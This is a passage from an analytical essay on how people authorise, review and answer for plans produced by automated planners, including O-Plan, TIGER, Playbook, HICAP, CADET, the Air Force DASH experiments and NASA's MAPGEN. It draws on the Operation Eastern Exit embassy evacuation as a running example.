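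More seriously, users lost track of which plan they were working on. When its current plan failed, O-Plan could switch to an alternative while the user was still thinking about the old one. An operator giving authority could therefore approve one plan and get another. Drabble and Tate recall the same problem with an earlier planner for resupplying naval ships at sea. Its developers had added a notepad that kept separate notes for each alternative. Drabble and Tate concluded that O-Plan should distinguish the options that matter to a user from the alternatives it tries during its own search.

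*Generation of Multiple Qualitatively Different Plan Options*, by Tate, Dalton and Levine, describes a later Web demonstration that did have explicit options, set out in a table with one course of action per column. The task assigner could split a course of action into two, add requirements to one of them, and authorise O-Plan to plan only to a chosen level. The task library had three levels, roughly for objectives, the main planning and further detail.

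This implemented authority to plan for each option and level. The paper does not describe authority to execute individual phases, and it still presents comprehensive authority management as an intention. There is therefore no documented trial in O-Plan of the most distinctive part of the 1993 design, releasing a plan for execution one phase at a time.

### Rules about when to ask

Under O-Plan's scheme, an operator has to give authority before work can go ahead. In TIGER, the prototype described in *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001), agents could instead act freely unless a human supervisor had set a rule. Each agent was a program controlling one of the simulated trucks and helicopters that gathered information after a hurricane in Central America.

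A permission rule requires an agent to get the supervisor's approval before it takes a certain kind of action. One of Myers and Morley's examples requires approval to abandon a survey task with a priority above 3. A consultation rule requires the agent to leave a decision to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base.

Each rule can also state the circumstances in which it applies, including what the agent believes, what it is trying to achieve and what it is doing at the time. For the evacuation, an operator might write:

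- Ask permission before starting TRANSPORT if any evacuee is unsearched.
- While in radio contact, consult about where to land.

The condition about radio contact lets a helicopter crew that has lost its radio land without waiting for an answer.

A supervisor can change Myers and Morley's rules during an operation. For example, the supervisor could let the agents choose routes freely in the morning, then require permission after shooting starts near the embassy. Myers and Morley contrast their rules with earlier authority models, which were usually fixed and often followed an organisation's structure.

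When a supervisor refuses permission, the agent works down its ranked list of plans until it finds one it may use or has none left. This keeps the agent working, but its next choice may be no better. TIGER has separate labels for abandoning, postponing and transferring a task. If a supervisor refuses to let an agent abandon a survey, the agent might postpone it instead, because the rule covers only abandoning. The survey would still not happen, and nobody would have asked the supervisor about the delay.

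The rules also depend on someone labelling the actions correctly. In TIGER, a missing label could lead an agent to act without asking. This is more serious than the consequence in Myers's earlier work on advice, where a missing label could lead the planner to propose a plan the operator didn't want.

People can follow the purpose of a rule as well as its wording. In Mogadishu, the American ambassador, James Bishop, told the rescue force to use deadly force only if people came over the walls with obvious hostile intent or the situation became much worse. Bishop didn't want any side in the civil war to think the Americans were intervening against it. When a gunman fired at two Marines on the embassy's water tower for 15 to 20 minutes, their commander ordered them to hold their fire and come down. According to Siegel, the Marines would have been justified in shooting under any reasonable rules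 of engagement. An agent that only compared labels could not have taken Bishop's reason into account.

TIGER enforced permission rules for decisions about which tasks to take on or drop. Myers and Morley treated human-computer interaction as outside the project's scope and reported no experiment with supervisors. It is therefore unclear whether people could write rules that caught the important decisions without producing more permission requests than they could read.

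### Delegating at a chosen level

Another way to divide authority is to copy how people delegate to each other. A manager might tell an experienced colleague only what to achieve, but give a newcomer detailed instructions. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue that people can delegate to machines this way if both share a hierarchical model of the tasks. Their approach became known as Playbook, after the book of shared plays that a sports team learns.

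With the evacuation library as the shared model, an operator could give any of these instructions:

- Evacuate the embassy.
- Evacuate the embassy, using escorted pick-up to gather people.
- Evacuate the embassy, using escorted pick-up with this escort and these two vehicles.

The program works out whatever the operator leaves open. The operator can therefore specify GATHER closely and leave TRANSPORT entirely to the program.

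Delegation and O-Plan use levels in nearly opposite ways. In O-Plan, the task assigner sets the level at which the program must stop. In delegation, the operator specifies the task down to some level, and the program takes over below it. Delegation suits an operator who trusts the program with details, while O-Plan's limit suits one who wants to read the outline before the program goes further.

Delegation also describes authority more exactly than an overall "level of automation" does. Miller, in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, observes that each such level covers a range of fairly similar relationships between people and machines. Miller and Parasuraman redefine level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations for particular tasks. Unlike the label "semi-automatic", a list of tasks and permissions would show an operator whether the evacuation planner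 may choose the escort.

The three approaches also differ in what happens when an operator overlooks something:

| Approach | What the operator sets | Result of an oversight |
|---|---|---|
| O-Plan's scheme | How deeply the program may plan, and which phases people may carry out | Work waits for authority |
| Permission and consultation rules | Which actions and decisions need the operator | The agent acts without asking |
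| Delegation | Which parts of the task to specify | The program fills in the rest |

Waiting is the safest result when a mistake would be hard to undo, but during an evacuation it can be dangerous too.

Playbook has more experimental support than the other two. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, studied people supervising several robots in RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag, and found that a flexible delegation interface improved the combined performance of people and robots. This is good evidence that people can direct machines effectively by choosing how much to delegate, but weaker evidence about approving plans, because a team can do well in a game even if its supervisor misses the faults in a plan.

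Delegation also depends on the operator's understanding of a task matching the program's definition of it. Suppose the operator believes that escorted pick-up includes searching people at the roadside, but the method contains only ASSIGN ESCORT and COLLECT. The operator might then drop INSPECT from the evacuation as unnecessary, and nobody would search the evacuees.

### Who was to search the evacuees?

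Even when everyone has the authority they need, someone must still be responsible for each task. HICAP was meant to help with this by displaying tasks beside the units responsible for them. The forward command element, for example, was responsible for selecting assembly areas. Planners could also reassign tasks and change the chart of units.

HICAP's developers, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, used the missing search in Operation Eastern Exit to show why this mattered. They cited Siegel's report for the claim that nobody assigned the search to a ground team, but Siegel's account is different.

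The rescue force's planners had included an evacuation control centre, a team to process evacuees. They first outlined a force of 80 people in two helicopters, but a Marine general then limited each helicopter to 30 people. The planners cut the control centre's share of the first flight from three people to one. They did not think this was a serious problem, because a second flight was due to bring more people that afternoon. The full centre had 81 members, including military police to screen the evacuees.

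The first flight landed early on 5 January 1991 with one officer to run the control centre and a counter-intelligence warrant officer who mostly helped with its work. Nobody searched the 61 evacuees who left on the same helicopters. While boarding, one asked a crew member what to do with an automatic pistol, and the crew confiscated it.

The commander at the embassy asked for 44 more people, mostly for the control centre. The regional naval headquarters tentatively agreed, but within an hour it told the helicopter crews not to return unless absolutely necessary. It refused another request that afternoon. The remaining 220 evacuees also flew out unsearched, although the search should have protected the flights. Sailors and Marines searched the evacuees and their luggage aboard ship and found no more weapons.

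Siegel's account suggests that a unit was responsible for the search. If HICAP had displayed this plan, INSPECT would probably have appeared beside the evacuation control centre, and a planner looking for unassigned tasks would have found nothing wrong. But the unit had too few people. The helicopters stayed on the ground for about an hour, so even if both men had done nothing but search, they would have had just under two minutes (2 × 60 / 61) for each evacuee and their luggage.

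To catch this problem, a planner would need to compare each unit's work with the people it has in place at the time, and repeat the check whenever the plan changed. Suppose INSPECT had the condition "a screening team is present", and the second flight made it true. When headquarters cancelled the flight, a planner like O-Plan could have put the unmet condition back on the agenda. The commanders might still have cancelled the flight, since every flight put a crew at risk, but they would have seen that they were also giving up the search.

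Siegel also describes confusion about who could give orders. The Marine general who imposed the passenger limit may no longer have had authority over the force. Another commander, who had not received the original orders, told the ships to slow to 14 knots to save fuel, although higher headquarters wanted them to travel as fast as possible. O-Plan's scheme assumes a single task assigner. If several headquarters gave instructions, it would also need a record of who could authorise what and a way to resolve conflicting instructions.

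### Who answers for the plan?

At least three kinds of responsibility were involved in the missing search. The control centre was responsible for doing it. The commanders who cut the team and cancelled the second flight were responsible for approving a plan with too few people. Others were responsible for the information the planners relied on, which served the same purpose as an automated planner's task library.

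That information was poor in several ways (the map, for example, dated from 1969), and Siegel recommends regular reviews of the material that embassies supply for evacuations. HICAP's library would have needed similar reviews. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues write, in describing its case from Eastern Exit, that an escorted transport gathered all the evacuees into the embassy. But Siegel reports that armed convoys brought in 22 people from a nearby American compound and 39 Soviet citizens, while Somali police, for a fee, helped bring in 15 Britons. An attempt to collect a group of South Koreans failed because they did not trust the Somalis sent to fetch them. An operator who chose an escort because of this precedent could hardly be blamed for not knowing what Siegel reports, but somebody maintaining the library could have checked.

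An organisation can easily overlook these differences if its records contain only the name of the person who approved the plan. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists "approver" as one of five roles that users of AI agents can take. Suppose an operator approves the evacuation, and an unsearched passenger then fires a gun in the helicopter. The operator's name is on the approval, but the display showed a unit beside INSPECT, and the operator may have had no way to find out that its members were still on a ship.

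The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, despite having had little control, and so protect the system's reputation. Siegel mainly attributed the missing search to the size of the team rather than blaming the officer running the control centre. But a record that listed only tasks and units would have made that officer appear responsible.

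The argument that approvers have control because they can refuse is persuasive when refusing is practical. If the evacuation were due next week, an operator who knew that INSPECT had too few people could withhold authority for TRANSPORT until more arrived. In Mogadishu, however, looters had put ladders against the embassy's wall, and keeping 61 people there until somebody could search them might have been much more dangerous than flying them out unsearched.

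People probably check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for a decision, which is a good reason to name an approver. But this justifies holding approvers accountable only for faults they had a fair chance of finding. Blaming them for a wrong map or a cancelled flight they had not heard about would not make them better at finding such faults, and it might give the people who could fix those faults less reason to do so.

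Accountability can also be divided. The operator can answer for ignoring a visible warning, the library's maintainers for a faulty method, and headquarters for cancelling a flight. This requires more detailed records than a signature. O-Plan's design helped because every decision that changed a plan, whether made by a person or the program, went through a module that could record who was responsible. Tate reports that some versions of the Edinburgh planners kept such records.

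The display in the Web demonstration could hide the same information. It marked a finished plan green and a plan with warnings orange. In Tate and colleagues' example, the task assigner accepts several warnings, mostly about using every available resource of some type, and the plan's column turns green. A commander who saw only the colour could not tell whether the plan never had warnings or someone had accepted them all.

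For the evacuation, a useful approval record would list the option, the phases authorised for execution, the level of detail displayed at the time, and any warnings or open agenda items the operator accepted. If the display showed only GATHER, INSPECT and TRANSPORT, the record would show that nobody had asked the operator to judge the escort. If the display went into enough detail to include ASSIGN ESCORT and COLLECT, the record would show that the operator had the chance to object, but not that they had read that far.

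## What army officers did with machine-made battle plans

An approver who can see every step of a plan may still not read them all, especially if there are several hundred. CADET, the army battle planner, produced plans of that size, and two experiments recorded how officers responded to them. In one, nine officers graded plans without knowing whether CADET or a human staff had made them. In the other, eight officers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, planned one operation by hand and another with a set of tools that included CADET.

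### From a commander's outline to 500 actions

An army commander usually gives the planning staff a map sketch and a short written statement outlining each course of action. One course of action might be to send a task force along a named route to destroy an enemy battalion. Three to five officers then spend two to eight hours on wargaming, the US Army's term for working out the supporting tasks, assigning units, estimating losses and supplies, and predicting how the enemy will react.

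CADET typically started with 2 to 20 high-level tasks and often expanded them into as many as 500 detailed actions, according to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016). CADET did much of this work in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

CADET expanded the tasks in batches of about 10 to 20 activities, starting with the most important and most constrained. After each batch, it scheduled the new activities, chose routes and estimated losses and supplies, so that later expansions could take the results into account. It also added enemy actions to the plan. For example, a unit moving forward through another unit's lines is exposed to artillery, so if the enemy had guns within range, CADET added an enemy bombardment, followed by a friendly attack on those guns. It did not predict further moves in the exchange, because the developers found that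 doing so added detail without making the plan more useful.

Kott and colleagues acknowledge that a large part of the plan could be wrong if an intelligent enemy would avoid the predicted reaction. A reviewer therefore had to judge the enemy's predicted reaction as well as the friendly plan.

CADET had only one expansion procedure for each kind of activity, which contained all the choices, whereas HICAP, the evacuation planner, often had several methods for a task. For example, CADET's procedure for laying a minefield added a move if the unit was too far away and a resupply if it had too few mines. CADET therefore didn't have to search through alternatives, but officers had no list of methods to compare, such as the list of two for GATHER in the invented evacuation.

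CADET rarely backtracked either. When it ran into a conflict, it finished the plan anyway, highlighted the faults and left them to the user. Most were timing faults, but others included insufficient supplies or a force too weak for an engagement. Ground, Kott and Budd, in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*, describe how CADET marked an activity as "questionable" if it needed resources already committed elsewhere.

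The developers chose this design because officers often knew a way around a problem that the program could not find, or were willing to accept the risk, and they could judge this better with the whole plan in front of them. Suppose that searching the evacuees takes two hours and the helicopters can wait for only one. A planner that backtracks might return no plan, whereas one like CADET would show the whole evacuation with INSPECT highlighted, and the operator could look for more searchers or override the time limit. But like O-Plan's agenda, the highlighting covered only the kinds of fault that the program had rules for.

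Officers could also have CADET expand a plan about ten subtasks at a time and make changes between steps. Kott and colleagues report that users typically did this only a few times. Once they knew the system and trusted its conclusions, they let it expand the whole plan at once.

Users stopped stepping through the expansion after a few plans. This was a reasonable way to save time, since a plan of 500 actions would take about 50 steps, and at 30 seconds a step an officer would need 25 minutes to watch it expand. But stepping through was probably the best way to see how a high-level task led to a particular action. Kott and colleagues give no counts, and they did not test whether users missed more faults after they stopped.

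### Reading the synchronization matrix

CADET could animate a finished plan on a map, but its main display was a synchronization matrix, a table that army staffs already used for recording plans by hand. Each column is a period of time. Each row is a function, such as intelligence, manoeuvre, fire support or logistics, and the cells contain the units' tasks. A very small matrix for the invented evacuation might look like this:

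| Function | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | ASSIGN ESCORT | | INSPECT | |
| Movement | | COLLECT | | TRANSPORT |

The matrix clearly shows what everyone is doing in hour 2, which the decomposition tree does not. However, it separates steps that belong together. It puts ASSIGN ESCORT and COLLECT, the two halves of escorted pick-up, in different rows, and it puts ASSIGN ESCORT in the same row as INSPECT, which belongs to another part of the tree.

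In this respect the matrix is closer to a flat plan. A real matrix can include a task's objective, which restores some of the missing information, and CADET's users could click on a cell to look up the unit and location. Kott and colleagues do not describe any display of the tree itself, so their experiments are evidence of how officers handled a hierarchical planner's output, but not of whether seeing the hierarchy would have helped.

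### Nine judges and twenty packages

For the judging experiment, Kott and colleagues took five brigade-attack scenarios from past Army exercises, along with the matrices that human staffs had written for them. They then ran CADET on the outlines those staffs had used. A retired Army officer reviewed CADET's matrices and changed or deleted no more than 2 to 3% of the entries in each.

The researchers also disguised who had made each plan. They prepared each human plan in two versions, one in its original style and one with standard abbreviations and no spelling mistakes, so that it looked machine-made. CADET's plans also came in two versions, one machine-like and one with added spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms. Five scenarios in four versions made 20 packages, each with a sketch, a statement, a matrix and a questionnaire.

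The nine judges were Army and Marine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels on active duty. Each received four randomly chosen packages, no two from the same scenario. They graded each plan from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility, and again for completeness and thoroughness. They also compared it with the plans they usually saw in the Army. A grade of 5 meant typical quality.

CADET's plans earned a mean grade of 4.2 and the human staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Ground and colleagues report that CADET did better in two of the five scenarios, worse in two, and tied in the other.

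The difference in grades is small, but the experiment had too few evaluations to establish that the plans were equally good. Nine judges graded four packages each, which makes 36 evaluations. If half of them were of CADET's plans, and the standard deviation of the grades is taken as 2, the standard error of the difference is about 2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67. This gives a 95% margin of roughly 1.3 points either way. CADET's plans could have been a point and a half worse on average or a point better, so the experiment rules out only a very large gap.

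The four versions also suggest that the judges may have responded to appearance. Kott and colleagues give the means for the two undisguised versions. The other two follow from the overall means, if each version counted equally:

| Who made the plan | Undisguised | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| CADET, with light editing | 4.4 (looked machine-made) | About 4.0 (looked human-made) |
| Human staff | 3.9 (looked human-made) | About 4.9 (looked machine-made) |

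The human plans scored about a point higher after somebody tidied them up without changing their content. With only about nine evaluations per version, this could easily be chance. Still, the gain is five times the difference in scores between CADET and the human staffs, which is a reason to be careful about treating the grades as a measure of whether a plan would work.

Some judges strongly disliked CADET's large, detailed matrices. Their comments suggested they thought a human staff had wasted time on so much detail. Judges also disagreed considerably about the same plan. None had a list of known faults to find, so a low grade might reflect a serious mistake, a matter of taste or simply too many cells.

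The difference in time was much clearer:

| | Human staff | CADET and one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 to 5 officers | 1 retired officer |
| Time | 3 to 4 hours | Under 2 minutes of computing, about 20 minutes of review and editing |
| Total work per plan | About 16 person-hours | About 0.4 person-hours |

This is a fortyfold saving in time, but Kott and colleagues had no records of how long the original staffs took, so they relied on estimates from people familiar with such exercises. They also left out the time to enter the outline into CADET, reasoning that a real headquarters would receive it in digital form. Even if entering it took an hour, the saving would be more than tenfold.

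### Three days at Fort Leavenworth

An Army battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth ran the other experiment, using a set of loosely connected tools called ICCES. Officers drew the outline in one program and built the written statement in another, and CADET expanded the result into a detailed plan. Rasch and colleagues (2002) report that eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part in two groups of four, with between 11 and 23 years of service. Kott and colleagues later described two teams of eight, but the 2002 paper was written closer to the event and describes the design in detail.

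The officers spent four hours of the first day learning the software. On the second day, one group planned an operation by hand while the other planned the same operation with ICCES. On the third day, the groups swapped methods and planned a slightly different operation. For each operation, each group had to produce three outlines and a full matrix for the one it considered best, with no time limit.

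The groups using ICCES edited only about 10 to 15% of the entries in the machine-made matrix. Plans from the two processes led to roughly the same estimates of mission duration and friendly losses. Rasch and colleagues concluded that the tools could shorten the analysis of a course of action by several hours.

The officers found the matrix hard to understand, even though its layout was conventional. Rasch and colleagues suggest that a matrix may work well as shorthand for one's own thinking but poorly for presenting someone else's. A few words in a cell can remind a staff that has spent four hours arguing about an attack why a unit is there, but an officer who receives the same cell from a program has no discussion to remember. The matrices' size made them even harder to understand, and Rasch and colleagues thought that such a system needed an animation to present the plan.

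This explanation is plausible, though the experiment did not test it by giving officers a matrix from another human staff. That comparison would have helped show whether officers find other people's plans hard to read in general, or whether CADET's level of detail or style is the more likely cause.

The officers also wanted ICCES to update the sketch and the statement when they changed the matrix, which it could not do. In the evacuation, an officer might replace ASSIGN ESCORT and COLLECT in the matrix with CALL IN and RECEIVE, while the outline still described an escorted pick-up. A commander who read only the outline would then approve a plan the staff no longer intended to carry out. Editing the outline and expanding it again would avoid the mismatch, but might overwrite other changes the staff had made to the details. A planner that keeps the decomposition tree can use it to connect the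 outline to the matrix.

Rasch and colleagues also looked for evidence that such tools make officers less creative or their plans easier for an enemy to predict, and found none. They argue that the software did not limit the officers' tactics because the officers drew the outline themselves. This argument is convincing for the outline, but less so for the hundreds of details that CADET added by rule. The experiment was also unlikely to detect either effect, because it used only two scenarios and nobody tried to predict the plans.

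The researchers also say they could not run enough trials for valid statistics or fully account for the officers' personalities. After the swap, the groups had also had a day to get used to working together, and one group had to remember its software training for two days before using it.

### What few edits can mean

Rasch and colleagues took the low edit rate to mean that the officers were "in agreement with the overwhelming majority of the plan". But officers who did not understand an entry might also have left it alone.

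A simple calculation shows why the edit rate cannot separate the two. Let f be the share of entries that are faulty, d the share of those faults that the officers find and correct, and g the share of sound entries that they change anyway, perhaps as a matter of style. The edit rate e is then:

e = f·d + (1 − f)·g

Three very different reviews could all produce an edit rate of 12%, which is within the range at Fort Leavenworth:

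| Faulty entries (f) | Faults found (d) | Sound entries changed (g) | Edit rate (e) | Entries still faulty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 40% | 30% | 0% | 12% | 28% |
| 0% | No faults to find | 12% | 12% | 0% |

The officers in the first row did excellent work. Those in the second approved a plan with errors in more than a quarter of its entries. In the third, the plan was already sound and the editing was unnecessary.

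Some evidence suggests that the officers agreed with the entries they left unchanged. They were experienced, and they changed enough entries to show that they were not accepting everything the program produced. The finished plans compared well with the manual ones, and the judges in the other experiment gave CADET's lightly edited plans ordinary grades. In some cases, deferring to the program may also have been right. Ground and colleagues report that users who planned continuous surveillance by drones tended to overlook the time each aircraft needed for refuelling and maintenance. CADET included this time, so an officer who left that part of the schedule alone would have had a better plan than one who changed it.

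However, the same officers had difficulty understanding the matrix they were editing, and it is hard to see how they could have agreed with entries whose purpose they could not follow. The similar estimates of mission time and losses are only modestly reassuring, because they came from planning analyses rather than from carrying out the plans. A plan with a good overall estimate can also contain individual errors, such as the wrong destination for one company.

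The retired officer in the judging experiment changed at most 2 to 3% of the entries, about a fifth of the rate at Fort Leavenworth. It is unclear why the rates differed. CADET's plans may have been better in the judging experiment, or the retired officer may have been less demanding, less thorough or more familiar with the format. The scenarios were also different.

I would give agreement somewhat more weight for familiar, routine entries and very little for the rest. Neither paper reports how many of the edits corrected faults that CADET had already highlighted. That number would be useful because correcting a highlighted fault shows that an officer noticed the highlighting, but not that they understood the plan, as correcting an unmarked fault would.

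Researchers could measure d directly by inserting known faults into a plan that several experts had checked, then counting how many the officers found. In the evacuation, they might delete INSPECT, send the escort to two places at once, allow ten minutes to search 61 people, or route the vehicles over a bridge that the briefing described as weak. Each fault tests something different. A program can easily detect the double-booked escort, for example, but only a reader of the briefing would know about the bridge.

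The experiment should also include plans without planted faults, to show how often officers change correct entries. Half the officers could work from the matrix alone and half from the matrix with the tree, then swap for a second plan, much as the groups did at Fort Leavenworth. Eight officers with ten faults each would give 80 chances to find a fault per round. That is enough to distinguish a reviewer who finds nearly every fault from one who finds very few, but not enough to measure a small benefit from the tree.

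Officers who suspect a trick in such a test will read more carefully than they would in the field at three in the morning. Faults invented by researchers may also be easier to spot than those a planner produces itself, so using real mistakes from early versions of the planner would help.

### The Air Force's comparison of AI and human planners

More than twenty years later, the US Air Force compared newer AI tools with human planners in an experiment called DASH 3, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and an in-house Air Force team supplied the tools, and American, Canadian and British military personnel took part. The official account, by Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results for courses of action:

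| | Time to produce | Viable and tactically valid | Not viable or valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI tool | Under one minute | 97% | 3% |
| Human planners | About 19 minutes | 48% | 52% |

The last column is 100% minus the validity rate. The table also compares the best of several tools with the typical human result, and Henley gives no validity rates for the other tools.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained its design in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (January 2026). The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The experiment deliberately put participants under pressure, giving them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and tools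 received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company that made the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand so that its software could use them.

A human score of 48% under these conditions is weak evidence of how an experienced staff would do on a familiar problem. But real crises are often unfamiliar too, and a tool that can keep track of 20 pages of missile statistics has an advantage. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

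It is also unclear who judged the plans. Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation to the Air Force, and Henley does not identify the judges or their criteria. Neither account mentions whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. The CADET experiment was smaller, but Kott and colleagues described their judges, their grading scale and how they disguised the plans, so readers can judge how far to trust the grades.

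Both comparisons tested how well machines make plans, not how well people check them. One participant in DASH 3, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI-generated plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ground and colleagues had used almost the same phrase to suggest what a tool like CADET might provide. That is encouraging if the operator can tell which 20% needs work; otherwise, the operator has to check everything or accept some mistakes.

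In DASH 2, an earlier experiment in the series held in summer 2025, tools matched weapons to targets. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. But not all of the software's plans were viable. As an example of a mistake, Claude cited choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Such a plan could look complete, and a reviewer would need to know the weather and how the sensor worked to reject it.

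The volume of plans is another problem. The Department of War reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. An operator who spent ten seconds reading each one would need nearly 17 hours. The department said the software was about as accurate as humans, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Even at 90%, a set of 6,000 would contain 600 invalid solutions, so operators would need an automatic way to rank or filter the set.

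In a solicitation issued before the experiment on courses of action, and reposted by BidNet Direct, the organisers said they planned to measure the speed and accuracy of decisions by people and machines working together, the opportunities they missed, and the operator's confidence in the solution. Measuring the whole team's accuracy is a good idea because it includes the operator's corrections. Confidence is harder to interpret, since an operator can feel equally sure about a sound plan and about one with a fault they have overlooked. The figures Henley reports do not show how many bad suggestions the operators caught.

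In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for three tasks: identifying what was happening, matching capabilities to it and generating courses of action. One officer, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), said that a team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. That leaves roughly ten minutes for each, including any checking. Ohlund said that the data were still being analysed. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers another experiment in the series, describes measurements of the process and the demands on operators but gives no error rates for the plans. Future experiments could add a few plans with known faults, such as using an infrared weapon under heavy cloud, to the tools' suggestions and count how many the operators approve.

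## Evidence from space missions and controlled studies

MAPGEN, a planning program for Mars rovers, has a documented record of daily use, unlike any of the hierarchical planners described so far. NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, in January 2004, and their operators used MAPGEN to plan each rover's next day. Experiments with pilots and students, and field trials built around a disaster-response game, add evidence about how people treat plans proposed by a program.

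This evidence bears on whether users like a tool, whether they plan faster with it, and whether they find more faults in its plans. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an operator who skips the checking will finish sooner but find fewer faults.

### Planning a rover's day

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, reports that the team had only 19.5 hours to analyse a rover's latest data, agree on a plan and send the commands for the next Martian day. Scientists requested more observations than the rover could fit in so that none of its capacity would be wasted. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner then used MAPGEN to build a plan that obeyed the safety rules and stayed within the rover's resources.

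The operator had to understand the finished plan well enough to present and defend it at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, if all went well, accepted it with minor changes.

MAPGEN was a constraint-based planner, not a pure HTN planner. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues explain in *MAPGEN* that it combined an existing plan editor with a new constraint-reasoning system. It had a hierarchy, since activities expanded into sub-activities and rules linked the timing of each activity to that of its parts. But the editor expanded an activity without regard to the situation, whereas an HTN planner tests preconditions to choose among methods.

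Much of MAPGEN's reasoning concerned time. In one of Bresina and colleagues' examples, a scientist wants three images of the atmosphere, at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the starting times in minutes, the limits on neighbouring images are:

30 ≤ t₂ − t₁ ≤ 360
30 ≤ t₃ − t₂ ≤ 360

Suppose that three images must start at least 30 minutes apart, with the first no earlier than 10:00 and the third no later than 12:00. The second must then start between 10:30 and 11:30. If the current plan has the images at 10:00, 10:45 and 11:30, and the operator drags the second to 11:20, MAPGEN moves the third to 11:50 to keep the minimum gap. If the operator tries to drag the second image past 11:30, it stops at 11:30.

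Some limits came from the planner's own choices. The rules forbade moving the arm while the rover was driving, so the planner had to put one before the other, often arbitrarily. When the operator moved the drive, the arm activity moved ahead of it to preserve that order. Operators sometimes wanted to swap the two, so the developers added a "super-move" that suspended the planner's ordering choices until the operator had finished.

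Whenever MAPGEN had to adjust a plan, it also searched for a version close to the one already on the screen. Comirem's developers similarly preferred local repairs to a complete recalculation.

### The button operators avoided

Operators could choose how much of the planning to hand over:

| Function | What MAPGEN did | How operators used it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Built a whole plan from the requested observations | Rarely |
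| Plan selected goals | Added the observations the operator selected to the existing plan | Often |
| Place selected goals | Put one activity as near as possible to a time the operator chose | When they wanted finer control |

By its own measure, the number of observations in the plan, "Plan all" came close to the maximum possible. But Bresina and colleagues report that its plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. The plans also often did not reflect preferences that nobody had encoded, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing.

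Adding a few observations at a time gave operators a similar plan, but they understood it better and could adjust it as they built it. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which is useful when a deadline is near.

Unlike the rover operators, Army officers who used CADET soon let it expand whole plans at once. The approval meeting may explain some of the difference, because a rover operator might have to explain a puzzling entry to the scientist whose observation it had displaced, while an officer in an experiment could leave such an entry alone. This is only a plausible guess, since the two programs also differed in many other ways and neither team of developers published counts of how often people used each function.

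MAPGEN's sub-activities did not make its automatic plans easy to explain. They showed how the rover would carry out an observation, but the people at the meeting also needed to know why one observation came before another and why a third was missing. A decomposition tree can also leave out these reasons. If one escort has to collect evacuees from two towns, the tree shows that each collection needs the escort, but not why the northern town comes first.

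### Explanations with hundreds of constraints

Bresina and colleagues say the clearest lesson from their observations is the need for better explanations. Operators particularly wanted to know why the planner could not do something, such as fit in another image or move an activity past a certain time.

MAPGEN could report a "nogood", a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied at once. Operators found nogoods useful when editing constraints. During plan building, however, a nogood could involve hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used the feature, to debug the program.

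The explanations grew so long partly because people and the planner were building the plan together. Each new observation added constraints that the planner did not have when it ordered the earlier activities. A conflict could therefore involve many of those earlier ordering decisions, along with the sub-activities of every activity concerned.

To keep MAPGEN responsive, its developers also limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority. The planner rejected an activity when the search reached this limit, so a rejected observation might have fitted after a longer search.

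Bresina and colleagues shortened the explanations in steps. One step replaced all the sub-activities that mattered only for an activity's length with a single statement of that length. Another combined runs of durations and scientists' constraints, which the operator should already know. On examples from the mission, these steps typically cut a nogood to about a tenth of its length. That would reduce 300 constraints to about 30, which is still a lot to read before a meeting.

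They also proposed letting the operator open any part of the summary to see the constraints behind it. This would make the explanation itself hierarchical, which seems a promising use of hierarchy because the operator would start from a particular conflict instead of reading the whole plan. They reported no test of the shortened explanations with rover operators.

Operators had other requests that MAPGEN could not meet. They wanted to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule, to protect part of a plan from automatic changes, and to ask what they would have to give up for a longer drive. PASSAT already allowed unmet conditions to stay in a plan. MAPGEN's developers had designed a way to switch rules off and on but never had the chance to build it.

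The mission shows that people can work with an automated planner every day and take responsibility for the results. It is weaker evidence about how well they check its plans, because Bresina and colleagues do not report how many faults the approval meetings caught or missed.

### Mars Express and the "glass box"

Mission planners for the European Space Agency's Mars Express probe had to decide which data to send to Earth and when. The probe could point its instruments at Mars or its antenna at Earth, but not both at once, so it had to store its observations and send them later. Its memory was divided into separate stores, and when one was full, new data could overwrite old data.

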